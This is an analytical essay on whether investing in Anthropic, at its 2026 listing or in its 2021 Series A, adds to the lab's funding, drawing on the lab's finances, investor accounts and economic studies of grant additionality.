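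Suppose our entrepreneur turns down an allotment of $100 million, or about 1.2 million shares. The banks offer it to the next investor in line, and whoever accepts gets shares worth $117 million at the end of the following day. Someone would almost certainly accept, so Anthropic receives $100 million either way.

Anthropic sold about 1.27 billion new shares, counting the private placement, at $14.17 below their first-day closing price. At the closing price, they would have raised $18 billion more, equal to 180 investments of $100 million. Anthropic couldn't have known the closing price in advance, and companies often set a price that will let their shares rise on the first day. Still, it could probably have charged a few dollars more, and each extra dollar per share would have raised about $1.27 billion. If Anthropic had been desperate for money, raising the price would have been easier than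 finding one more investor.

Anthropic's $97.17 reflects one day's trading and may have been a brief burst of enthusiasm. WGCU reports that shares in SpaceX, which had listed in June at about $135, climbed above $200, fell to about $108 and then returned to near the listing price. But demand that week is what matters for who would have taken the entrepreneur's allotment, and other people wanted the shares even though the Nasdaq index had fallen by more than 11% since early October.

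Index funds buy with little regard for price. They hold shares in proportion to each company's weight in a stock market index, so they have to buy once a large company joins the index. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that these funds would want roughly $19 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Head Topics. This demand, too, would exist with or without a safety-minded investor.

Anyone who has bought Anthropic shares on the exchange since the listing has paid another shareholder. The purchase helps the lab only if it raises the share price and Anthropic later sells new shares or pays staff in shares.

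### What another dollar does inside the lab

Even a cheque that increases the sum Anthropic raises could make little difference if Anthropic already has more money than it can use.

In a prospectus passage quoted by the Substack newsletter thezvi, Anthropic states that it had raised $141.1 billion by June 30, 2026, and that it held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. Those holdings total $131.7 billion, equal to 93% of the amount raised. A few weeks earlier, PitchBook (2026) had written that Anthropic "has deployed $126.8 billion in total capital", apparently treating the money it had raised as money it had spent.

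Timing is part of the explanation, since the Series G and H made up $95 billion of the total and had closed less than five months before June 30. Anthropic also had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to thezvi, so it wasn't drawing down its savings. Amazon had promised to invest up to $20 billion more, according to Fortune (2026). An extra $100 million in May would have raised Anthropic's balance from $131.7 billion to $131.8 billion, and would initially have gone into money-market funds.

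#### The bills to come

The cash supports spending commitments much larger than the cash itself. Anthropic has agreed to rent or buy computing power, mostly in advance, and published totals for these agreements range from $265.6 billion to $900.9 billion, depending on what they include.

The public prospectus of October left its total blank. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) added up the individual deals in the document. Reuters had earlier seen a confidential draft, which CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes. Two UA.News summaries of Fortune articles, *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) and *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), give further totals, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) takes one from the last filing before the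 listing.

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Minimum purchases agreed by June 30, 2026, without equipment leases | Tom's Hardware |
| At least $518 billion | Spending with six partners over ten years, about 80% of it due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity | CNA |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 | UA.News |
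| $782–807 billion | All the deals named in the October prospectus, adding minimums, upper limits and estimates together | Tom's Hardware |
| $895.4 billion | Data centre commitments through 2045, from the updated prospectus | UA.News |
| $900.9 billion | All compute and infrastructure commitments, from the latest filing | NDTV Profit |

The due dates matter more than the total. Over $70 billion falls due in the next 12 months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). After the listing, Anthropic held $237.2 billion. That is more than three times the amount due in the first year and about half the amount due by 2030, before counting revenue from customers, which had reached a run rate of $81 billion by the end of October.

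If Anthropic ran short of money, it couldn't easily cut its largest contracts. Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimums regardless of use, and that only a default would end the Broadcom leases. But Anthropic can leave its deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Additional money might therefore matter most if it let Anthropic keep a contract like this in a bad year. At full delivery the SpaceX deal costs about $3.1 billion a month, so $100 million would pay for about one day.

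#### Chips are scarcer than cash

Anthropic would have used more computing power in 2026 if it could have got it. Its prospectus, quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Some of the shortage comes from its suppliers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) reports that, according to an October draft, Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to provide all the capacity it needs.

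More cash doesn't quickly solve that problem. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and short-term capacity usually costs more per unit. Extra money in May 2026 could at best have bought a small amount of expensive capacity immediately or helped reserve some for late 2027.

If the dollar did eventually buy computing power, most of it would probably go to research and development. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. The prospectus doesn't break down computing among these uses, so the share that goes to safety research is unknown. The Series H announcement said the money would fund safety and interpretability research, as well as more computing capacity and new products. thezvi reads the prospectus as describing a business built around recursive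 self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. People who expect that to go badly would consider an extra dollar for research harmful.

### Evidence that money still limits the lab

Anthropic's contracts with suppliers suggest that money still matters to it, despite how much cash it has. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. It raised the Series G and H in those six months, then signed about $245 billion of new minimum commitments, this time including leases. A supplier that builds data centres for one customer wants to know that the customer can pay, and would probably have been much more cautious with a lab that had $10 billion in the bank.

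Lenders still see a risk. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi. Under a deal with Broadcom, Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. UA.News reports that the notes carry 9% interest, and that if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes at a 15% discount to the market price. Google and AMD have tied some of their funding to the use of their equipment. Anthropic says money from the listing could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and funding sources.

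Anthropic could use extra share capital to replace some of its borrowing. Raising $100 million from investors instead of issuing $100 million of Broadcom notes would save it $9 million a year in interest, less whatever the cash would have earned in the bank. It might also avoid buying equipment just to get the loan that comes with it. But Anthropic already had over $130 billion it could use for this before the listing. If it still chooses to issue the notes, it does so because it wants to keep its cash for something else, and another $100 million is unlikely to change that decision.

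Anthropic's choice of shareholders is also weak evidence that very large sums were hard to raise. The Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, invested in the Series F and G. MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, helped lead the Series G and joined the Series H. A lab that could easily raise enough money elsewhere might have avoided the questions raised by having foreign governments as shareholders. In 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller, few other investors could invest that much. But the founders may not have minded those questions, and by the Series G they had plenty of other bids.

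The sums involved are in the tens of billions. Without the Series G and H, Anthropic would very probably have less computing power on order today, but that doesn't mean each investor in those rounds is responsible for a proportional share of it. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital, an IPO research firm, who called Anthropic "well-capitalized" even before it listed and thought the listing would add "valuable financial flexibility". A $100 million investment increases the cash that provides this flexibility by 0.04%.

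### Where the turned-away money goes

An investor who gets fewer Anthropic shares than they wanted has money left over, and in early 2026 there were other frontier labs to invest it in. While Anthropic was raising its Series G, The Decoder reported that xAI had just raised $20 billion and that OpenAI was planning a round of up to $100 billion. In March OpenAI raised $122 billion at an $852 billion valuation, according to TechCrunch figures cited by Anintent. Its round, too, was larger than the press had first reported.

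Many investors are willing to back more than one lab. Microsoft promised up to $5 billion to Anthropic while holding about 27% of OpenAI, according to Fintool's *Anthropic Closes $10-15B Funding Round at $350B Valuation* (2026), written by an AI agent. MGX is sharing the cost of OpenAI's Stargate data centres, according to CNA, and has invested in Anthropic twice. Sequoia Capital joined Anthropic's Series G and helped lead its Series H. Fintool's *Anthropic's $25 Billion Mega-Round Redraws AI's Investor Battlelines* (2026), by the same AI agent, reports that Sequoia also owns shares in OpenAI and xAI, and describes this as a break with Silicon Valley's old taboo against backing competitors.

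That taboo would have helped a safety-minded investor who wanted to support Anthropic without supporting its rivals. If a fund could own only one lab and had chosen Anthropic, it wouldn't have moved money to OpenAI when its Anthropic order was cut back. Now it might. But a fund that owns both may decide separately how much of each it wants. If Sequoia had already settled on a sum for OpenAI, getting $95 million less of Anthropic wouldn't necessarily change it. The overlap in investors shows that displaced money can reach a rival, but not how much does.

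The rival's gain also depends on how many investors are waiting to join its own round. By June 2026, Fortune was reporting claims that existing OpenAI shares were less in demand than Anthropic's. Suppose our entrepreneur's $100 million adds $5 million to Anthropic's round and displaces $95 million from other investors. Suppose also that a fifth of the displaced money, $19 million, goes into an OpenAI round with fewer investors waiting, and that a third of this adds to what OpenAI would have raised anyway. OpenAI then gains $6.3 million, more than the $5 million Anthropic gains. The fractions are invented, but they show how an investor could pick the lab she trusts most and end up giving more money to its competitor.

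Some of the displaced money probably goes into shares of the labs' suppliers. Gerstner said that Altimeter had reduced its holdings in AI infrastructure, such as chipmakers and data centre builders, while it was asking for $5 billion of Anthropic stock. If it got only part of its order, it could put the rest of the money back into those holdings. On the day Anthropic set its price, Harbor Capital launched a fund that invests in companies linked to Anthropic. Its largest holdings include Amazon, Alphabet and Broadcom, according to Asianet Newsable. All three supply Anthropic with computing power, and Alphabet also owns Google, which builds rival AI models, though these share purchases bring the companies no new money directly.

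## Early rounds: who else would have funded Anthropic in 2021

In 2021 Anthropic was a new company with no product and no revenue. Many people who accept that one more investor hardly matters in a $65 billion round think each investor mattered far more in 2021. They reason that few others were willing to fund the company, so an investor who stayed out would have left a gap that might have kept it from starting at all. They also credit the first investors with attracting later ones, and so with some of the billions that followed. There is evidence on each of these claims, though much of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

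### The Series A

On May 28, 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A led by Jaan Tallinn. The other named investors were Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave of Infotech, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. The list includes no venture capital firm, but it ends with "and others".

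Anthropic planned to spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on. It would build prototypes and hire researchers, engineers and operations staff. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the company aimed to deploy such systems eventually but expected to focus on research in the near term. A fund looking for a return would have found no product or release date in the announcement.

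Published valuations for the round differ. *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* (Singh) gives $461 million, while *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), from the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev, gives $623 million. The gap is larger than the $124 million raised, so including the new money in only one of the figures can't fully explain it. The Business Times' *Low-profile VCs set for US$100 billion windfall from Anthropic IPO* supports the higher figure. It reports that a valuation of $1.4 trillion would be about 2,300 times Anthropic's value when Anjney Midha, an early investor, first backed it in 2021, which implies a value of about $610 million at that time.

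If these are post-money valuations, the Series A investors bought between 20% and 27% of the company. That is roughly three to four times the share Anthropic sold in each of its recent rounds.

Tallinn supplied less than half of the money. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* cites a Forbes estimate that he put about $60 million into Anthropic in total, some of it in the next round in 2022.

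### Tallinn's account

In 2025 Tallinn discussed the round in a public online exchange with an essayist who had criticised the AI safety community for supporting Anthropic. He wrote that people who ask why he invests in a technology he fears, as many do, usually assume, wrongly, that without his money AI would not have happened or would have arrived much more slowly. In his view, prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. He thought that in most alternative histories, venture capital firms would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they funded several other companies founded by people who had left OpenAI.

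The essay's author disagreed. He argued that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up if Tallinn and Moskovitz had refused, and that it could have lost much of its support if the wider safety community had also turned against it. He acknowledged that the community would have alienated the founders and lost both its influence over them and its share of the profits. He still thought it would have been better to coordinate and keep another company out of the race to build human-level AI.

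Tallinn replied that the founders would have had no more difficulty setting up the company or raising a similar sum, and might have got a better price for their shares. He thought they had picked investors like him because they didn't want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. He allowed that being able to point to investors who shared the company's aims might have helped it recruit its first staff.

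The critic then largely conceded the point about funding, accepting that by 2021, the year before ChatGPT, venture capitalists were probably interested enough for Anthropic to raise a few hundred million dollars. His concession adds little to the evidence, because he seems to have relied on what Tallinn had just told him.

Tallinn is well placed to know, but he may not have seen how other investors reacted. Semafor reports that he contacted Amodei as soon as he heard Amodei was leaving OpenAI, while CzechCrunch reports that he was among the first people the founders approached. In both accounts he was involved near the beginning, possibly before anyone had pitched the company to a venture firm.

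He also has a stake in the answer, though it isn't obvious which way that would bias him. If the money would have come anyway, he bears less responsibility for a race he considers dangerous, but he also gets less credit for a lab he has called far more safety-conscious than any other he has seen.

A better reason for doubt is that Tallinn, the lead investor, reportedly didn't expect the investment to make money. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* relays this from a CNBC report based on people familiar with the investment. Venture firms do back companies that will probably fail, as long as a success would pay enough. But if the lead investor didn't expect a profit, funds investing only for profit seem less likely to have offered a higher price. By 2025 investors valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion, which probably made it hard to remember how unpromising the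 company had looked.

### The investors who said no

Midha tells a very different story about the same period. He was an angel investor, someone who puts their own money into young companies. The page for his April 2026 interview on the 20VC podcast, *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), states that 21 of 22 venture capital firms turned Anthropic down.

According to Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, a summary of the interview, Midha had introduced the founders to these firms, and most of the firms asked what GPT-3 was. Several of the founders had built GPT-3, a language model, at OpenAI. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網's *Anthropic估值4年暴增380倍！公司如何被21家創投拒絕到上看8000億美元？* adds that Tom Brown, one of those founders, called Midha in 2021, and that most of the firms liked the direction but wanted proof. The founders had hoped to raise $500 million but cut their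 target to $100 million when that failed.

This $100 million round is almost certainly the Series A, though Podcast Digest calls it a "seed", meaning a company's first sale of shares, usually a small one. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list of investors, describes the Series A as Anthropic's first institutional financing, and the year, the size and the valuation at which Midha invested all fit.

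The story seems to combine events from several years. Podcast Digest credits Sam Bankman-Fried and Amazon with helping complete the round, but Bankman-Fried invested in 2022 and Amazon in 2023. Some of the 21 refusals may therefore have come during later fundraising attempts. The summary also misspells several people's names, so the reasons it gives for the refusals are less certain than the number of refusals, which the show itself published.

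Midha has an interest in the story. He stands to make a great deal of money from an investment he says nearly everyone else was too ignorant to make, and he now runs a company he presents as an alternative to ordinary venture capital.

But other reporting agrees with the main point. Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) reports that venture capitalists "weren't sold" on Anthropic in 2021, when it was trying to raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Forbes that investors then did not see AI as "this supersexy, exciting thing". Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO is a win for venture* reports that some well-known firms disliked how much capital the business would need. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table* reports that some firms declined to invest for years because they distrusted Anthropic's unusual structure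 and emphasis on safety over sales.

#### What the refusals imply

A refusal rate of 21 in 22 sounds worse than it is, because a company needs only one lead investor. Suppose every other venture firm also had a 1 in 22 chance of agreeing, and each made up its mind independently. Approaching 50 more firms would then have given Anthropic a 90% chance of at least one yes:

1 − (21/22)^50 ≈ 0.90

Venture capitalists talk to one another and many of them had the same doubts, so the real chance was probably lower. A firm that agreed might also have offered only $10 million, leaving most of the round to fill.

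The reduced target matters more than the number of refusals. If Anthropic wanted $500 million and could raise only $124 million, this round was very different from the later ones, in which it turned money away. Other investors had already put in about as much as they were willing to, so eS in the earlier formula was close to zero. An extra $10 million from someone worried about AI would have added nearly $10 million to the total.

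There is some evidence against this. The final $124 million was more than the reduced target of $100 million, so Anthropic may have had a few more offers than it needed by the end. It may also have stopped raising money because the founders didn't want to give up more than a fifth or a quarter of the company at that price.

Tallinn and Midha could each be partly right. Tallinn's claim that Anthropic could have raised the same sum doesn't depend on venture firms, because rich individuals or a large technology company might have supplied it. But 21 refusals are much harder to reconcile with his claim that venture capital would have funded the company from the start in most cases, or with his suggestion of a better price.

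According to Newcomer, venture firms objected to Anthropic's structure and its focus on safety, both of which the founders could have changed. With an ordinary structure and a plan for a product, the same team might have raised $124 million from those firms. Newcomer also reports that Anthropic told investors it wanted no venture firm to own more than 2%, so that none would have outsized control. This fits Tallinn's view that the founders were wary of venture capital. But a company can set such a limit much more easily when investors are competing to get in, and it is unclear whether the founders could have set one in 2021.

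### One refusal or many

Tallinn and his critic disagreed partly because they were considering different counterfactuals. Tallinn was mostly defending his own decision, which means imagining that he declines and everyone else behaves as before. The critic imagined all the safety-minded investors declining and the wider community also discouraging people from working at the company.

If Tallinn alone had declined, others who shared his worries could have put up much of the money he invested. Äripäev put his wealth at €474 million in 2024, while Moskovitz had billions. In 2022 FTX bought about $500 million of non-voting shares in Anthropic, four times the entire Series A. So within about a year, at least one more investor interested in AI risk could have funded the whole first round.

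Suppose Tallinn invested $50 million in the Series A, and there was a 20% chance that nobody else would have supplied that money. His investment then raised Anthropic's expected funding by $10 million, or 20 cents for each dollar he put in. The $50 million and the 20% are both guesses, but 20 cents is several times the 4.6 cents per dollar estimated for an order in the 2026 listing.

If all the safety-minded investors had declined, Schmidt, McClave and some unnamed others might still have invested, along with any venture firms Anthropic could persuade. The safety-minded investors' effect on the total raised therefore depends on how much those firms would have offered, and the best guide to that is how much venture firms invested in similar labs.

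### Similar labs and their first investors

Tallinn compared Anthropic with other companies founded by people from OpenAI. Several labs with comparable founders raised their first large sums between 2021 and 2025. ChatGPT was released during that period, in November 2022.

| Lab | Founders' background | First large round | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | $124 million, May 2021 | Wealthy individuals and a nonprofit |
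| Cohere | Google | $40 million, September 2021 | Index Ventures (lead) |
| Adept | OpenAI and Google | $65 million, April 2022 | Greylock and Addition (leads) |
| Inflection | DeepMind and LinkedIn | $225 million, May 2022 | Greylock and wealthy individuals, among others |
| *ChatGPT released* | | *November 2022* | |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | $1 billion, September 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and other funds |
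| Thinking Machines | OpenAI | About $2 billion, July 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz (lead) |

The funding of Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines shows that Tallinn's description became true. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and two partners raised $1 billion for Safe Superintelligence within three months of announcing it. They had no product, planned not to sell one until they had built a safe superintelligence, and had put safety in the company's name. By 2024, whatever had kept venture firms away from Anthropic in 2021 no longer deterred them. But ChatGPT had by then shown how many people would use a language model, so these rounds are poor evidence of what investors would have done before its release.

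Cohere, Adept and Inflection are better comparisons, and they give Tallinn's view some support. All three were young companies that built large AI models and had little or no revenue. Venture firms had backed them within a year of Anthropic's Series A, so some investors evidently did know about GPT-3. Cohere's round came less than four months after Anthropic's.

Cohere and Adept raised much less than Anthropic, however, and both planned to sell tools to businesses. Inflection raised more, but one of its founders, Reid Hoffman, was a billionaire and a partner at Greylock. The table also leaves out teams that asked for money in those years and didn't get it, since few outsiders would have heard of them. 2021 was a record year for venture capital, so a general shortage of money doesn't explain why so many firms refused Anthropic.

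These rounds give a rough range for how much safety-minded investors added. Suppose they supplied $100 million of the Series A, and venture firms would otherwise have put in as much as Cohere or Adept raised in their place. Anthropic would have raised $35 million to $60 million less, so each dollar from the safety-minded investors added 35 to 60 cents. If Inflection is the better comparison, they added nothing, but if Midha's 21 firms were typical, they might have added nearly the whole $100 million.

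### Whether Anthropic would have started at all

Much of the founding team had committed by the time the round became public. On June 2, 2021, AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reported that at least nine other OpenAI employees had joined the Amodeis. They had left good jobs, which suggests that they would have tried to build the company with less money. But companies often announce a round some time after agreeing on it, so they may have left partly because someone had promised them funding.

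The wage bill also makes a complete failure unlikely. Anthropic had about 40 people when it announced its Series B in 2022. If each cost $500,000 a year, the team cost $20 million a year, and half of the Series A would have paid for three years. A smaller round would mainly have meant less computing power, so the company would have trained smaller models or made a deal with a large cloud provider sooner.

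Anthropic might also have made up the difference a year later. Singh reports that the Series B raised $580 million at a valuation of $3 billion, about five times the higher estimate for 2021. If Tallinn alone had stayed out, the main effect could have been to delay the money. But the Series B relied on much the same kind of investor. If all such investors had refused both times, Anthropic would have had to replace up to $704 million before any venture firm had led one of its rounds, which would have been far harder than replacing Tallinn.

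A shortage of money could have changed how the company behaved. According to Semafor, Tallinn said that Anthropic could have released its chatbot Claude much earlier but held it back to deal with safety concerns. A lab running out of cash would have found that harder. If the founders did want to keep the profit motive out of their early strategy, investors like Tallinn gave them room to do that, which a fund expecting a product might not have, even if it had invested the same amount.

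Even a small chance that Anthropic would never have started without an early investor can outweigh everything else that investor does. Anthropic now owes more than $70 billion for computing power over 12 months. If Tallinn's refusal to invest would have created a 1% chance that Anthropic never started, he is on average responsible for $700 million of that. This reasoning doesn't apply to an investor who put $100 million into the Series H.

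But without Anthropic, much of this activity would have gone on elsewhere. The founders would probably have worked for another lab, many of Anthropic's customers would have bought a rival's model, and the chips would have had other buyers. An early investor might still have changed the number of serious competitors and who runs them. It is unclear whether an extra competitor does more good than harm, and Tallinn had doubts about this from the start.

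### Whether later investors followed the first

Commercial investors were slow to follow Anthropic's first investors. In the Series B, Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, and the other named investors came from Bankman-Fried's circle. Singh reports that in 2023 Spark Capital became the first venture firm to lead an Anthropic round, two years after the Series A and several months after ChatGPT appeared.

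Spark's stated reasons for investing had little to do with who already owned shares. Yasmin Razavi, the partner who argued for the investment in two long memos, told Forbes it was "a big leap of faith", which she justified by noting that the people behind Anthropic had created GPT-3. Anthropic announced that she joined its board in connection with the round. Most other venture firms stayed away. Singh reports that several were more interested in OpenAI, and Forbes reports that they feared spending billions on a company that had fallen behind.

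Menlo Ventures, which first invested in Anthropic in early 2023, had trouble fitting the company into any of its funds. Mint reports that Anthropic was too young for Menlo's growth fund and too expensive for its venture fund. Menlo made a small investment anyway because, its partner Matt Murphy explained, the firm could hardly lead in AI without backing one of the leading companies. Menlo was responding to the AI boom, and there is no sign that Tallinn's presence reassured it. Newcomer reports that some funds distrusted the focus on safety, so owners known for fearing AI could even have put some of them off.

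The early money helped attract the later money indirectly. Forbes reports that Anthropic's first billionaire backers paid for an early version of Claude, though not for the training it needed to compete with ChatGPT. By 2023, a venture firm could judge both the team and a working model. Any other investor who paid for that model would have had the same effect, so the safety-minded investors deserve credit only to the extent that nobody else would have paid.

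### Recruiting and reputation

The first investors may have mattered most in recruiting, the subject of Tallinn's one concession. A new lab needs a few dozen unusually skilled people, many of whom could earn more elsewhere. Some people joined Anthropic because of its stated purpose. One employee has written that he joined in 2021 because he thought it was an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well for humanity. Leading figures in the safety community were encouraging engineers to apply, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, still recommended the company in 2025.

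None of this shows that people joined because of the shareholders. Applicants could judge the founders by the founders' work, which included well-known research on AI safety. Still, someone who feared that a lab would give up on safety when it needed to make money had good reason to ask who owned it, and in May 2021 Anthropic could name owners who shared that fear. If this persuaded two of the first 40 people to join, it affected 5% of the team. The effect on the company's work would be the difference between what those two did and what the people hired in their place would have done.

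A late investor can hardly contribute in this way. PitchBook counts more than 300 investors in Anthropic, according to Singh, and few engineers would choose an employer because it had gained one more.

An investor who has doubts about a company can also do harm by lending it their name. Tallinn's critic argued that people take an investment as an endorsement, and that criticising the company then becomes socially harder. Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, turned down a chance to invest partly to avoid signalling approval. Tallinn wrote that the same worry had made him hesitate, and that he had discussed it at the time with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent pessimists about AI. He doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, though he allows that a difference may still appear.

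Investing didn't stop Tallinn from criticizing Anthropic. He told Semafor that the company was "dealing with dangerous stuff" and that he wasn't sure it should be. But he gave the interview about two years after the Series A, when many of the first employees had already joined. The critic suggested that investors with such doubts should publish them before they invest, so that engineers thinking of applying can consider them.

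## What studies of public and subsidised venture money show about timing

Nobody seems to have measured additionality across AI labs, and much of the evidence on Anthropic's first round comes from people whose memories of it conflict. But economists have studied other funders, mostly governments, that back young companies for reasons besides profit. These economists have looked at whether private investors would have funded the companies anyway, and sometimes at whether the answer changes as a company ages or as private money becomes easier to find.

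### Companies that just won or just missed a grant

The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) gives research grants to small American companies through 11 federal agencies. Early studies disagreed about its effects. Lerner found that companies with grants grew more than similar companies without them, while Wallsten found that the grants displaced private money, an effect economists call *crowding out*. Companies that win grants may be better than those that lose, so it is hard to tell what the grant itself did.

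In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Howell avoided this problem by comparing companies that narrowly won US Department of Energy grant competitions with companies that narrowly lost. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), an earlier draft of the study, explains that a first grant of up to $150,000 paid for about nine months of early testing, and that winners could then apply for a further $1 million. The department took no shares in return.

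Each competition had about ten applicants. Officials ranked them, and a separate office decided how many to fund, usually one or two. The officials didn't know that number when they ranked the applicants, so they couldn't place a favourite just high enough to win. If the office funded two companies, the third narrowly missed a grant. Its later results are therefore a good guide to how the second company would have done without one. Economists call this comparison a *regression discontinuity design*.

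The method works only if the companies on either side of the award cutoff were similar before the decision. Howell compared 1,872 applicants right next to the cutoff and found that 9.1% of the winners and 8.4% of the losers had already raised venture capital, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

They diverged after the decision. The small early grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and more than half of the effect appeared within a year. Of every 100 narrow winners, about 19 raised venture capital, of which roughly ten would have done so without the grant and nine would not. At $150,000 each, 100 grants cost $15 million, or about $1.7 million for each additional company that raised venture capital. Even in this programme, crediting the grant when a winner later raised venture capital would be wrong about half the time.

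Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2024), in *The causal effects of R&D grants*, used the same kind of design to study a European Union programme for small and medium-sized companies. They also found that receiving a grant made a company more likely to sell shares later, and that the effects tended to be larger for smaller and younger companies.

Howell measured the grants' effect on the winners, not on the whole market, so the winners' gains could include venture money that would otherwise have gone to other energy companies. She found no sign that winners took money from the losing applicants. The effect was about as large when the competing applicants came from different cities, where they were less likely to approach the same funds. But she couldn't test whether the money would otherwise have gone to companies that never applied.

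### Young companies and scarce money

The early grants most helped the companies that private investors had the most reason to avoid. The table, based on Howell's 2014 draft, shows how much the grants increased the chance of later venture capital. Each row comes from a separate regression, so the groups don't average to the overall figure.

| Companies | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
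| All | 9 |
| Under 3 years old | 16.8 |
| Older than 3 years | 9.2 |
| Under 10 years old | 13.6 |
| 10 years or older | 4.7 |
| New technologies, such as solar and wind | 18.1 |
| Established technologies, such as coal and gas | 7.2 |

The grant's effect was also smaller when private money was plentiful. When the number of American venture deals in the two years after a grant was one standard deviation above average, the effect was 5.3 points smaller, a drop of more than half the overall effect. Of the findings in these studies, this one is the closest to the question of oversubscribed rounds, and it points in the expected direction. It isn't conclusive, because Howell found a smaller and statistically insignificant difference when she counted deals over one year instead of two, and she warns that other economic conditions could explain the pattern.

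But she also found that the grants had a larger effect in cities with a lot of venture capital than in cities with little, which she calls a puzzle. A possible reason is that a grant can attract venture investors only where some are already present.

Howell also concluded that the grants helped companies because they used the money to show that their technology worked. Oscilla Power, a wave-energy company in Seattle, won a grant in May 2011 to test its design and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Winning did not seem to serve as a seal of approval, since the officials' rankings did not predict which companies would succeed, and nearly all of the thirty venture capitalists Howell interviewed saw no such value in a grant. Her conclusion fits the evidence that Anthropic's early money attracted later investors more by paying for a working model than through the names of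 the people who supplied it.

### The larger, later grant

The $1 million grant had no consistent effect on whether a company later raised venture capital. Howell's joint estimates for the two grants range from a fall of 4 percentage points to no change, but they are imprecise enough that an increase of up to 12 points is possible. Even a 12-point increase would mean spending over $8 million on grants for each additional company that raised venture capital, about five times as much as with the small grants.

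In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), a report for the department, Howell found that the early grant increased a company's employment by about 19%, while the later one had no statistically significant effect on jobs, payroll, revenue or wages. Too few companies competed for the later grants to compare those just above and below the cutoff, so she compared all winners with all losers. That should have overstated the later grant's effect, since the winners were probably better companies to begin with.

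The later grant went to a different set of companies, so its results don't show that late money does nothing. According to the 2014 draft, 37% of early winners never applied for the later grant. Of those, 19% raised venture capital within two years of their first grant, compared with 8% of applicants that won and 9% of applicants that lost. In an overview of her research, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell attributes the missing applications to rules that excluded companies with majority investor ownership and companies that had changed their business strategy. Founders also told her that the paperwork was hardly worth it once they had private money.

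So the later grants went mostly to companies that private investors had passed over. A safety-minded investor in a late AI round, by contrast, is buying into a company that other investors also want. In both cases, though, the companies with the best prospects no longer need the extra money. Howell writes in the same overview that grants seem to crowd out private investment among larger companies that win many grants.

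### When governments invest alongside private funds

Governments also buy shares in young companies, through venture funds that they own or support. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) compared companies and markets across countries. Companies with both government and private venture investors raised more than companies with only private ones, and much more than those with only government ones. Markets with more government venture money also had more venture-funded companies and more money per company. If government funds had merely replaced private funds, these totals should have been about the same. Brander and colleagues conclude that government money mostly adds to private money.

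In the 2010 version of their study, Brander and colleagues found that companies with a moderate share of government money went public or were acquired more often than those with purely private funding, while companies with a large share did so less often. They attributed the poor results largely to investments made when private venture capital was abundant. Perhaps government funds in those years ended up with the companies that private funds had passed over. The good results came only from funds that governments supported but did not own outright.

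#### Canada's labour-sponsored funds

Canada instead used labour-sponsored funds, which raised money from ordinary savers. Cumming and MacIntosh explain in *Comparative Venture Capital Governance* that these savers got tax breaks on contributions of up to C$5,000. *Mutual funds that invest in private equity* (2007) reports that the funds had accumulated C$10 billion by 2005, and that their returns were poor and their annual expenses averaged more than 4%.

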